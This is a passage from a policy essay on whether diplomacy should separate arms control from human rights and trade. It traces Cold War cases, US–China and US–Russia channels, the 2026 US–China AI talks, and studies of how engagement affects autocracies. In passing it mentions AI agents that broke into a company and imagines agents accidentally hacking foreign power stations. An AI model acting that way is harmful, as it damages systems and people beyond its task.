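| 1987 | 8,155 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1988 | 18,965 | Reagan visits Moscow |
| 1989 | 71,196 | Emigration passes Jackson's benchmark |

Critics of the amendment point to the fall in Jewish emigration after 1973. Kissinger argued that Soviet rulers would see any public demand from abroad that they change their domestic practices as a "direct impairment of their authority", and Nixon said they would concede more in private. But according to Korey, emigration had already fallen by 40% in the first half of 1974, before Congress passed the amendment. Moscow may have been holding people back as a bargaining move, or fewer Jews may have wanted to move to Israel after the war of October 1973.

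The amendment's supporters point to the years when emigration peaked. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia article, argues that emigration rose sharply whenever Moscow wanted trade and other benefits from Washington, as in 1978–79 and again from 1989. Korey adds that in 1978–79 Moscow was also trying to win Senate votes for the second SALT treaty. He notes that communist Hungary gave written assurances about emigration in 1978 to get its own trade agreement. He thinks Moscow would have stopped Hungary if it had still opposed the amendment on principle.

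The timing does not fit well with another explanation, that emigration simply followed the general state of relations and fell in 1980 because of the quarrel over Afghanistan. A research bureau quoted in the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in summer 1979 to reduce emigration, months before the invasion. Jerry Goodman, who ran the National Conference on Soviet Jewry, said the authorities had tightened the rules on which relatives abroad could justify a visa. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Precipitous Decline in Soviet Jewish Emigration*, he denies any connection with international events.

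The decision of summer 1979 also counts against Korey's view, because the SALT treaty was then before the Senate and Moscow had strong reason to please American voters. Nor did emigration always rise when relations improved. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met President Ronald Reagan in 1985 and 1986, but the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* reports that emigration fell by 20% between those years.

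The best evidence that the Jackson-Vanik amendment changed Soviet policy is the Politburo session of March 1973, where Brezhnev cited the amendment as a reason to change course. The yearly emigration figures are weaker evidence, because emigration had already risen from 1,000 in 1970 to more than 31,000 in 1972, before Jackson formally introduced anything. The figures are still consistent with the view that the prospect of American trade encouraged Moscow to allow more emigration.

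### Carter and the second SALT treaty

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and tried to pursue human rights and arms control separately. He publicly criticised the Soviet treatment of dissidents and wrote to Andrei Sakharov, but Shindler's *Vance leaves empty-handed* notes that Carter had rejected linkage as a way of campaigning for human rights. In mid-March the KGB arrested Anatoly Shcharansky. Two weeks later Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, went to Moscow to propose much deeper cuts in nuclear weapons than Ford and Brezhnev had agreed in 1974, but Brezhnev rejected them.

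Opinions differed at once about why Vance's arms talks in Moscow had failed. In *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*, Carter said that his statements on human rights had played no part. Time's *Vance* reported that both the rights campaign and "what sounded like an arms ultimatum" had stung Brezhnev. A KGB memorandum in the Bukovsky Archive's *US concern about Shcharansky* (2016) told Soviet leaders that foreign diplomats saw the press attacks on the human rights campaign, and above all Shcharansky's arrest, as a sign that Moscow would not tolerate interference.

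The evidence mostly supports Carter. According to a Soviet record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1977), Dobrynin told Vance on 21 March, before the trip, that the proposals offered no real basis for agreement, and asked what the Soviet Union would get in return. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977) describes the Moscow discussions on other subjects as more positive, which would be odd if anger about human rights had ruined the visit. Carter's criticism probably worsened the mood, but the proposals would have failed anyway.

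Brezhnev then set a condition of his own, refusing an early summit with Carter until the two sides had agreed on a SALT treaty, as Time reported that July. The negotiators returned to the 1974 terms and made slow progress. The talks continued in July 1978, when Vance met Gromyko in Geneva while Shcharansky was on trial in Moscow. Carter responded to the trial by blocking the sale of an American computer to Tass, but he did not suspend the arms talks.

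Carter could keep arms control separate from other disputes with the Soviet Union in the negotiations, but not in American politics. In March 1978 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, warned that Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa could complicate SALT even if the administration imposed no linkage. A treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators could judge Soviet conduct as a whole.

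Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Over the summer, a dispute about a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate's work on the treaty. In November the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by only nine votes to six, so its ratification was already in doubt when Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in December. Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the treaty never came into force.

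Both countries broadly kept to the limits in SALT II, even though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended the treaty's chances of ratification in the Senate. This restraint did not depend on a Senate vote, so the invasion could not end it in the same way. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. In 1985 he had the navy dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over the limit. He gave up the limits in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and American forces exceeded them that November. The restraint lasted almost seven years because each side could see the other's missiles and neither gained much by building more.

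### Reagan and Shultz's four-part agenda

Reagan took office hostile to the Soviet Union and to most existing arms agreements. With George Shultz, his secretary of state from July 1982, he gradually settled on an agenda of human rights, arms control, regional conflicts and practical matters between the two countries. American officials raised all four subjects regularly but did not make agreement on one depend on progress on another. Shultz argued in 1984 that rigid linkage would let Moscow set the pace of the relationship.

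Private diplomacy brought an early success. Two families of Pentecostal Christians had been living in the American embassy in Moscow since 1978 because they were not allowed to emigrate. Reagan raised their case with Dobrynin in February 1983 and promised not to boast if Moscow let them go. They left that summer, and Reagan did not boast about it.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan denounced the attack but still sent his negotiators back to the missile talks in Geneva. The talks stopped that November over the weapons themselves, when the Soviets walked out as new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany. Nuclear talks did not resume until March 1985.

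The agenda did little for emigration at first. Only 896 Jews left in 1984, the lowest figure in the table. That changed after Gorbachev began wider reforms at home. In April 1987 Shultz attended a Passover meal in Moscow with refuseniks, people the authorities had refused permission to leave, and met Gorbachev the next day. Kosharovsky writes in *The Emigration Process from 1987 to 1989* that during the visit the two governments set up joint groups under their deputy foreign ministers to work on human rights problems. On the same visit Gorbachev offered to get rid of some of the shorter-range missiles that were holding up an arms treaty.

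The Americans remained wary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy*, Gorbachev told Shultz "Don't applaud yet" after outlining his plans for human rights. By that August, Moscow was giving exit visas to people it had refused for years, including some unknown to Western campaigners.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles on 8 December 1987. Reagan had promised to put human rights high on the summit's agenda, and thousands of demonstrators came to Washington to press him to keep that promise. But he did not make signing conditional on a level of emigration. Emigration in 1987 was less than a seventh of Jackson's benchmark, and the Senate still approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

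Jackson–Vanik meanwhile stayed in force, and no president waived it for the Soviet Union until December 1990. American policy in the late 1980s therefore linked trade to emigration but kept arms control separate, much as Sakharov had recommended from the 1970s. Reagan could keep pressing Gorbachev about emigration without risking the missile treaty, and the trade restrictions gave Moscow a reason to care.

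It is hard to say how much the agenda achieved. Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending, revive the economy and open up Soviet society, and he might have allowed more emigration whatever Reagan said. The agenda did give the two governments a place to settle individual cases once he was willing, and it had not required them to stop arms talks while he or his predecessors were unwilling.

### Gorbachev unties the missile talks

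The most damaging linkage of the 1980s was a Soviet one between different arms issues. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on huge cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev insisted on treating intermediate-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defence as a single package. He wanted Reagan to confine the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles partly from space, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

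Sakharov had returned from exile in December 1986. At a forum in Moscow in mid-February 1987, part of which Gorbachev attended, he argued publicly against the package. He thought a space-based defence would never stop a determined opponent, who could overwhelm or attack it for much less than it cost to build. He compared it to France's Maginot Line. He therefore argued that the Soviet Union could agree to deep cuts in long-range missiles without waiting for Reagan to give up his plan. If the United States later deployed a defence that really threatened Soviet security, Moscow could stop the cuts.

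On 28 February Gorbachev separated the talks on intermediate-range missiles from the package. Sakharov may have influenced him, but Gorbachev was hearing similar advice from inside the government. That same week Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, had sent him a memorandum in favour of separating the package. Gorbachev also did less than Sakharov wanted, since he kept long-range missiles tied to missile defence.

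The two cases are useful to compare because the same governments negotiated both at the same time. The talks that were not tied to missile defence produced a treaty in just over nine months. The talks on long-range missiles were still going on when Moscow dropped its condition on missile defence in September 1989, and the presidents did not sign a treaty until July 1991. Long-range missiles were a more complicated subject, so the condition does not explain the whole delay. But Gorbachev gave up very little by dropping it, because Reagan's missile defence system never came close to working as planned.

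### When linkage paid

Nixon and Jackson both gained something from linkage, but only when they asked for something Brezhnev could control. He could stop the diploma tax with an order, just as he could accept limits on his own missiles, but he had much less control over whether North Vietnam would stop fighting. The reward also had to be worth having, and an American negotiator had to be able to deliver it. Kissinger could not deliver the credits, because Congress was reducing them while he bargained.

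Because the Jackson–Vanik condition came from Congress, nobody could easily adjust it when the deal began to fail. The Senate constrained Carter in much the same way over SALT II, without passing any amendment. Presidents who plan to keep a catastrophic risk separate from other issues therefore have to consider whether they need Congress, which may not accept the separation.

Separate arms talks survived the trials of dissidents, an attack on an airliner and a war in Vietnam, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan stopped the Senate from approving a finished treaty. This record may make separation look more effective than it was, since both governments wanted arms control for their own reasons and would have tried hard to save it under any method. But it is evidence that a democracy can reach useful agreements on survival without first settling disputes about values or keeping quiet about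 them. Carter and Reagan both publicly criticised Soviet abuses and still signed major arms treaties.

### How AI differs

Governments owned the missiles, so Brezhnev and Nixon could promise to limit them and then give the orders. Private companies build most advanced AI, so an American president who promised to restrain those companies might need a new law, as Kissinger did for his promises on trade. Companies would also lobby over any bargain that involved chips. In February 1973 Soviet officials addressed 800 business people at a National Association of Manufacturers conference in Washington, hoping that American industry would defeat the Jackson–Vanik amendment. The House still passed the amendment's restrictions on credits by 319 votes to 80, but chip companies today may have more influence than those manufacturers did.

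Verification is also much weaker for AI. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, and both sides could watch submarines being built. This is why the two countries could keep to the SALT II limits for years without a treaty in force. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running an online shop. Informal limits on AI would be much harder to sustain, since each side would suspect the other of cheating and could seldom rule it out. Exchanges of testing methods and incident warnings depend less on verification.

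AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate and SALT II almost seven, while the main weapons stayed much the same. Chinese AI models seemed to close much of the American lead within a few months in 2026. The Soviet Union first met the Jackson–Vanik benchmark 14 years after the law passed. A similar condition would work far too slowly to reduce AI risk, even if it helped advance human rights.

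Interruptions also do more harm to AI talks than they did to nuclear talks, because AI changes faster. When nuclear talks resumed in March 1985 after almost 16 months, the negotiators were still discussing much the same missiles. The official AI talks stopped for more than two years after the Geneva meeting, and when they resumed, officials had to discuss models that could find unknown software flaws and agents that had already broken into a company.

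## Whether separate channels with China and Russia have survived crises

Recent talks with Beijing and Moscow have often broken down. Since 2022, China has twice stopped talks on shared dangers over Taiwan. Russia stopped implementing much of its last nuclear treaty with the United States over the war in Ukraine, and Washington also suspended nuclear talks. But American and Russian astronauts kept flying together, and both Moscow and Beijing still notified Washington of missile launches.

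### The oasis and the desert

John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, tried to keep climate talks separate from disputes over trade and human rights. An Asia Society essay calls this his first condition for cooperation and notes that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea early on. On 1 September 2021, while Kerry was negotiating in Tianjin, China, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that the Americans saw climate cooperation as an oasis, but that it was surrounded by desert and "could be desertified very soon". Kerry answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*.

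Kerry appeared to want the talks more than Wang did. China Daily's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), an official account, says the meeting took place at Kerry's request. Shi, in *Climate crisis*, thought China saw climate as part of a grand bargain, which left Kerry in an almost impossible position because Biden would not make concessions in exchange for progress.

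Despite Wang's warning, the two governments issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow that November. China carried out the warning nine months later.

### What China stopped over Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. On 5 August, China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended talks or cooperation on five other subjects, including crime, migration and climate (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It is fairly clear when six of these eight channels resumed.

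| Channel | First sign of its return | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022, after Biden and Xi met in Bali | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | January 2024 | 18 months |
| Maritime safety meetings | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Repatriation of migrants | June 2024, with a large charter flight | 23 months |
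| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

The military talks, which exist partly to prevent accidents, stayed closed much longer than the climate talks. They include the maritime safety meetings that Godek and Elmgren would use as a model for AI. While these meetings were suspended, Chinese pilots flew dangerously close to American aircraft. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The increase began before Pelosi's trip, so the suspension did not cause all of it, but it closed the forum where officers would normally have discussed the problem.

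Contact also failed during a crisis. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had already postponed a visit to Beijing. Either government might similarly refuse to answer a call on an AI incident channel, for fear of looking weak.

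American and Chinese regulators opened one narrow channel while the others were closed. On 26 August 2022, three weeks after China announced its measures over Pelosi's visit, they signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies. Without it, American law would have forced many of those companies off US stock exchanges. Beijing was still angry about the visit, but it faced a deadline and stood to lose a lot of money.

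On 17 July 2024 China also stopped talks on arms control and non-proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, and did not hold a second before Biden left office in January 2025. Other contacts continued. In September 2024 the regional commanders spoke, and China notified Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific.

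Two months after that, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had agreed to a statement on AI and nuclear weapons while refusing talks on nuclear arms. This is some of the best recent evidence for separation, although the statement required no inspections or further meetings, so Beijing had little to suspend later.

### What stopped with Russia, and what continued

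The United States was the first to suspend nuclear talks over Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it broke off a strategic stability dialogue that Biden and Putin had started the year before. Democratic governments find it hard to keep meeting officials from a country that has just invaded its neighbour, although supporters of separation usually worry that the authoritarian side will end the talks.

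New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, lasted longer. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to restart them. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, accusing the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack bases that housed Russian nuclear bombers.

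Russia stopped sharing most of the data the treaty required, and the United States later withheld its own. Russia said it would still respect the limits. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections.

The Biden administration tried to separate the issues again in 2023 by offering nuclear talks without preconditions. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, rejected the offer in January 2024 because of American support for Ukraine. Russia's suspension of New START lasted almost three years, until the treaty expired in February 2026. The war was only part of the reason the treaty ended. It allowed a single extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so they needed a replacement, and the war made one much harder to negotiate.

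Trump wants a new nuclear deal that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that Beijing has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the Shenzhen meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

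Warnings of missile launches continued after the treaty's inspections and data exchanges stopped. Russia said it would keep giving notice of long-range launches under a 1988 agreement. On 21 November 2024, it warned Washington through the same channel about half an hour before firing a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had no obligation to give the warning, but it had good reason to, because American officers might otherwise have mistaken the launch for a nuclear attack.

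Prisoner exchanges also continued. Russia freed the American basketball player Brittney Griner in December 2022 in return for an arms dealer, and a much larger exchange in August 2024 freed 24 people. Intelligence officers did much of the negotiating. Each side got the people it wanted at the same time, so neither had to trust the other for long. But a government that can trade foreign prisoners has a reason to arrest more of them.

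Cooperation on the International Space Station survived the war in Ukraine because each side depended on the other. Russian spacecraft did most of the reboosting that kept the station in orbit, while American solar panels supplied much of the power for the Russian section. The head of Russia's space agency made threats about the station in early 2022, but that July the two agencies agreed to carry each other's astronauts. An American flew on a Russian rocket in September, and a Russian flew on an American one in October.

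The European Space Agency, by contrast, ended its joint Mars rover project with Russia in 2022. The rover was still on the ground, so cancelling the launch put nobody in danger. Both projects were space partnerships with Russia during the same war, which suggests that cooperation on the station survived because the partners could not safely separate, rather than because space is a peaceful subject.

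### Chips, trade and the AI talks of 2026

The AI talks are less separate from trade than supporters of a narrow agenda would like. Treasury Secretary Bessent leads them for the United States, and China's commerce ministry says the first session took place "under" the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that follow-up work will go through the same mechanism. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the AI dialogue at their September summit, along with plans for tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods and a two-month extension of their trade truce.

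This arrangement could protect the AI talks or endanger them. As long as both governments want the truce to last, their trade officials will keep meeting and can discuss AI. If the truce collapses, the governments may have no other channel for the AI talks. The truce expires in January, and an American investigation due to finish by the end of 2026 could lead to more tariffs.

A trade dispute had already broken out before the AI dialogue's first session. In June 2026, a month after the Beijing summit, the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military. China retaliated by putting 10 American companies on its export control list and barring 46 from government contracts. Wendy Cutler, a former trade negotiator, said this showed "how fragile the bilateral truce is" (quoted in Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). The AI dialogue still began in September,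 though Beijing had no sessions to cancel in June.

The chip controls of 16 November were a harder test. The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil because it feared that companies would divert them to China. According to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), data centres anywhere in the world would also need a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. By one earlier estimate, such overseas rentals would make up nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

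Beijing objected at once. Its foreign ministry said the rule broke the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way". Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned.

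Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on human involvement in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he supported the new limits on remote access and said America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This was Washington's view. Beijing has not publicly confirmed the military understanding, so it is not yet clear whether Beijing would keep it separate from chips.

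China had not retaliated against the chip rule by 25 November. On 24 November, it extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. The suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, but sales to American military users remain banned, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

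This restraint is significant because Beijing had imposed the ban in December 2024, one day after an earlier round of American chip controls, and could have retaliated in 2026 simply by letting the suspension lapse. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), says that China is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retains "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices". The Commerce Department wrote the chip rule and the Treasury runs the AI talks, which may have made it easier for China to object to the rule while continuing the talks.

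Beijing also had reasons for restraint that had little to do with AI. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and because he was hosting in Shenzhen, cancelling the meeting would have spoiled his own summit. A better test of the channel would be whether specialists kept meeting, but neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's interview mentions the session planned for November.

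As of early December, the talks are only 11 weeks old, and the new chip rule has hardly begun to affect Chinese companies. The talks also haven't faced a dispute over Taiwan. Before Xi's September visit, the White House was reviewing an arms package for Taiwan far larger than the sales that preceded the 2024 suspension. If Trump approves it and the AI sessions continue, that will be much stronger evidence for separation than the Shenzhen meeting.

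### What has helped channels last

The cases differ in who ran the channel, its legal basis and what either side stood to lose by stopping.

| Channel | Run by | Legal form | Cost of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China climate talks | Senior envoys | Joint declarations | Low in the short term | Stopped for 3 months |
| US–China maritime safety meetings | Military officers | 1998 agreement | Low until an accident | Stopped for 20 months |
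| US–China audit inspections | Financial regulators | Signed protocol | Chinese firms could lose US listings | Agreed during the 2022 freeze |
| New START inspections | Specialist inspectors | Ratified treaty | Less knowledge of the other's weapons | Never resumed |
| US–Russia launch warnings | Duty officers | 1988 agreement | A launch could look like an attack | Continued |
| Space station | Space agencies | Agreement among partner governments | Danger to crew and station | Continued |
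| US–Russia prisoner exchanges | Mainly intelligence services | Separate deals | Prisoners stay in jail | Continued |
| US–China AI talks | Treasury secretary and vice-premier | Understanding between leaders | Low, except during an incident | Too early to judge |

The best explanation for these results is that governments kept the channels whose loss would have hurt them quickly and suspended those whose benefits were distant. Cancelling a meeting is also an attractive way to protest because it looks serious and does little harm to the government that cancels, especially if the other side wants the meeting more, as Kerry seemed to in 2021. The AI talks have some protection from this, since Xi has asked for closer coordination on AI risks while Trump has resisted new guardrails.

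Legal form made much less difference. New START was a ratified treaty with detailed rules, and Washington called Putin's suspension legally invalid, but nobody could force Russia to admit inspectors. The prisoner exchanges continued without a treaty. The AI dialogue has a weak legal basis because the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). On this evidence, a treaty alone would not be enough to protect the dialogue.

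Senior leaders are good at restarting talks. Biden and Xi revived the climate talks in Bali in 2022 and the military talks at Woodside in 2023, which lower-ranking officials could not have done. But a channel that depends on leaders also depends on their mood and their terms of office. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

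The Asia Society's study of the bureaucracy behind the AI talks argues that the channel opened in Geneva in 2024 failed to outlast Biden's presidency mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, rather than agencies with technical expertise and authority over advanced models. Specialists in a permanent agency might have kept up contact after the political appointees left. But the incoming administration had little interest in the talks and could have told the specialists to stop too.

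Politics can disrupt technical agencies too. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The Treasury has the president's confidence, but the Asia Society points out that it has only a small staff and little history of working on AI.

The missile warnings suggest a way to protect the most urgent part of the AI agenda. Russia and China sent warnings even after stopping wider nuclear talks, because warning served their own interests. An AI incident could create the same incentive. If an American company's AI agents accidentally hacked Chinese power stations, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that it was not an attack. The incentive would be weaker if the accident was embarrassing and Beijing might never find out who was responsible.

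A warning line would therefore be more likely to last if the two governments kept it separate from the dialogue on testing, because Beijing could then suspend the dialogue over Taiwan without closing the line. It would also need duty officers who could read a technical message at any hour, as launch warnings do. For now, the line would connect Bessent and He Lifeng, who would also be in charge of responding to a trade crisis.

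## Whether engagement has strengthened authoritarian governments

A channel that survived every crisis could still do harm if it helped an authoritarian government stay in power. Political scientists have tried to measure this effect, but most of their evidence concerns meetings between leaders and membership of regional organisations, which are quite different from a working group on testing AI models.

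### Presidential visits and survival in office

*State Visits and Leader Survival* (Malis and Smith 2020) followed 1,156 foreign leaders between 1960 and 2013 and recorded the years in which each met the American president. Leaders who met the president, in either country, had a 51–70% lower risk of losing office. This estimate controls for economic growth, the leader's age, protests, American aid and other visible signs of strength or weakness.

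The study used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a leader still in power will fall at a given time. Each factor in the model multiplies that risk. In one version, a visit by the president to the leader's country had a coefficient of −0.731, so it multiplied the risk by e^−0.731, or about 0.48. A visit would therefore have lowered a 10% chance of falling that year to about 5%.

Their explanation is that a visit makes plotters less confident that a coup would succeed, which has little to do with whether people think the ruler has a right to govern. Suppose a plotter gains δ if a coup succeeds and loses κ if it fails. The coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above κ/(δ + κ). If the loss from failure is three times the gain from success, that threshold is 75%. An American president has good intelligence and little time for a leader who is about to fall, so a visit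 suggests that the leader is secure. If the visit lowers the plotter's estimate from 80% to 70%, he won't attempt the coup, even if he despises the ruler.

Meetings reduced the risk of coups and other irregular removals more than the risk of regular ones, although the data include only 182 irregular cases. They helped most when the leader had recently faced unrest or when American human rights reports were especially critical of the country. The most surprising meetings therefore seem to help leaders the most, which suggests that summits with repressive leaders are not harmless.

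The true effect is probably smaller than 51–70%, because presidents avoid leaders they expect to fall and rely partly on secret intelligence that researchers can't include in a model. Malis and Smith accept that visits are both a cause and a consequence of survival. But they point out that coups are harder to foresee than election defeats, so if presidents were only choosing leaders likely to survive, the link should be weaker for coups. This makes some real effect likely.

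Unrest usually deters foreign leaders from visiting, but *Giving a hand to autocrats* (2025) found that it made authoritarian governments more likely to receive a visit from a Russian leader. A simple comparison of survival rates could therefore understate how much Russian visits help these governments survive.

Leaders also give something in return for American attention. In the year after a meeting, their countries voted more like the United States at the UN and bought more American goods. In 1978 the British government told the Queen that a state visit for the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was a "mandatory" part of an arms deal. *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024) models this kind of exchange, in which leaders make concessions to get a public show of support.

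American support for the Nicaraguan dictator Anastasio Somoza shows that a democracy can cooperate with an authoritarian government without publicly honouring its leader, though quietly arming a dictator is a poor model for AI policy. American presidents met Somoza four times between 1967 and 1971, then stopped as his position weakened, but American aid stayed high until he fell in 1979.

These findings apply much more to the Trump–Xi summits of 2026 than to the AI dialogue, because a meeting of engineers is no sign of whether the American president expects Xi to stay in power. Xi also seems very unlikely to lose office suddenly, so halving that risk would make little difference. The summits might have helped him slightly, but the two presidents would probably have met over trade even if AI had not been on the agenda.

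### Organisations dominated by autocracies

*Five Questions on How Dictators’ Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (Debre, 2025) describes how authoritarian governments use regional organisations to protect their rule. Debre's earlier statistical work covers 120 autocratic regimes and 70 organisations between 1946 and 2010. For each regime, she found the most autocratic organisation it belonged to and averaged the autocracy scores of the other members. She then estimated how long regimes lasted, allowing for growth, oil wealth, the type of regime and recent upheavals nearby.

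In Debre's model, regimes in highly autocratic organisations survived around 70 years, compared with around 40 years for those in much less autocratic ones. Membership in the highly autocratic organisations protected regimes against democratisation but not coups. Debre suggests that autocrats help each other against popular uprisings because an uprising can spread across borders, whereas a coup in a neighbouring country rarely threatens them. In 2011, for example, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf monarchies sent forces to Bahrain during mass protests.

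Debre's 2025 book extends the analysis to 2020 and to 119 regimes and 72 organisations, according to a review published by the CIA (2025). Any such study still has the problem that secure autocracies may be the ones that join these organisations in the first place. Debre added the share of autocracies in each region to her earlier model and still found the effect, which rules out one alternative explanation but not all.

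The earlier study also left out purely technical organisations, because Debre did not expect them to help regimes survive. It therefore provides little evidence about a US–China working group, which is technical and has a democracy as one of its two members. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a closer match, although it is global, has some democratic members and mostly offers training and technology. It would resemble the organisations Debre studied more closely if its members began sharing police intelligence or defending each other's crackdowns.

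### How Chinese citizens react

Foreign respect could also help Beijing win over its own citizens. An essay in ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices* argues that the government uses foreign acceptance as a substitute for elections.

*The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers* (Tan, Steinberg and McDowell, 2021) came closest to testing whether engagement strengthens authoritarian governments. In three online experiments between 2019 and 2021, Chinese respondents read good news, bad news or no news about one of Beijing's international projects. In the experiment on the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded, one group read that the bank had won global praise and attracted over 70 members. Another read that influential countries had refused to join and that the bank had financed fewer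 projects than expected. Everyone then rated their satisfaction with the central government from 0 to 10.

| Project | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Belt and Road | +0.02 | −0.24 |
| Investment bank | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| Vaccine aid | −0.12 | −0.16 |

None of the good news had a statistically significant effect on satisfaction. The bad news lowered it, though the result for the bank was only marginally significant. Tan and colleagues think good news made little difference because state media already report it constantly and satisfaction was already about 8 out of 10. On this evidence, foreign recognition gains Beijing little new support at home, but a visible refusal might slightly reduce its support. However, the messages about the bank combined recognition with the number of projects, so the results don't show which mattered.

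Foreign criticism can backfire. Gruffydd-Jones (2018), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, asked 1,200 Chinese internet users about women's rights in February 2016. Some first read a sentence in which a spokeswoman criticised China's record. When she spoke for the United States, the share of people with grievances about women's rights fell by around 6.6 percentage points, and willingness to sign a petition fell by 7.7 points. The same sentence from the African Union had no effect. The effect of the American criticism also disappeared when respondents read that the spokeswoman blamed the government and not the Chinese people.

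The party seems to understand this. Gruffydd-Jones found that its main newspaper, the People's Daily, reported foreign pressure over human rights at least 228 times between 1979 and 2011. The newspaper was more likely to report criticism from the United States, particularly when relations were tense.

A foreign leader's meeting with someone Beijing opposes can provoke a backlash in China. *Meeting the Dalai Lama and Perceptions of Democracy in China* compares Chinese opinion before and after President Barack Obama met the exiled Tibetan leader in 2011. After the meeting, patriotic respondents were 11.6 percentage points more likely to call China democratic.

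A newer experiment in *Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) suggests that the backlash depends on who hears the criticism. In June 2021, Gruffydd-Jones asked 1,163 Chinese respondents which of three articles they would like to read. About a third chose one on American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, and they were less nationalist than the rest. He then randomly assigned everyone to read either that article or one about monster films.

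The criticism had almost no effect on people who had wanted to read it. Among those who had not, satisfaction with the central government rose by 3 points and the belief that China is democratic rose by 5.2 points. Yet the same people became 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into how their government first handled the virus. Beijing can increase the backlash against foreign criticism by putting it on front pages, but doing so may also encourage questions it would prefer to avoid.

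The online experiments used samples that were younger, richer or better educated than the country as a whole, and they measured opinion within minutes. People in China may also hide their views from researchers. The results still weaken the claim that quiet AI talks would make Xi more popular, since even news of global praise did not raise support for his government. They also suggest that American officials who criticise Chinese abuses should blame the government by name rather than the country.

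### What Moscow wanted from Helsinki

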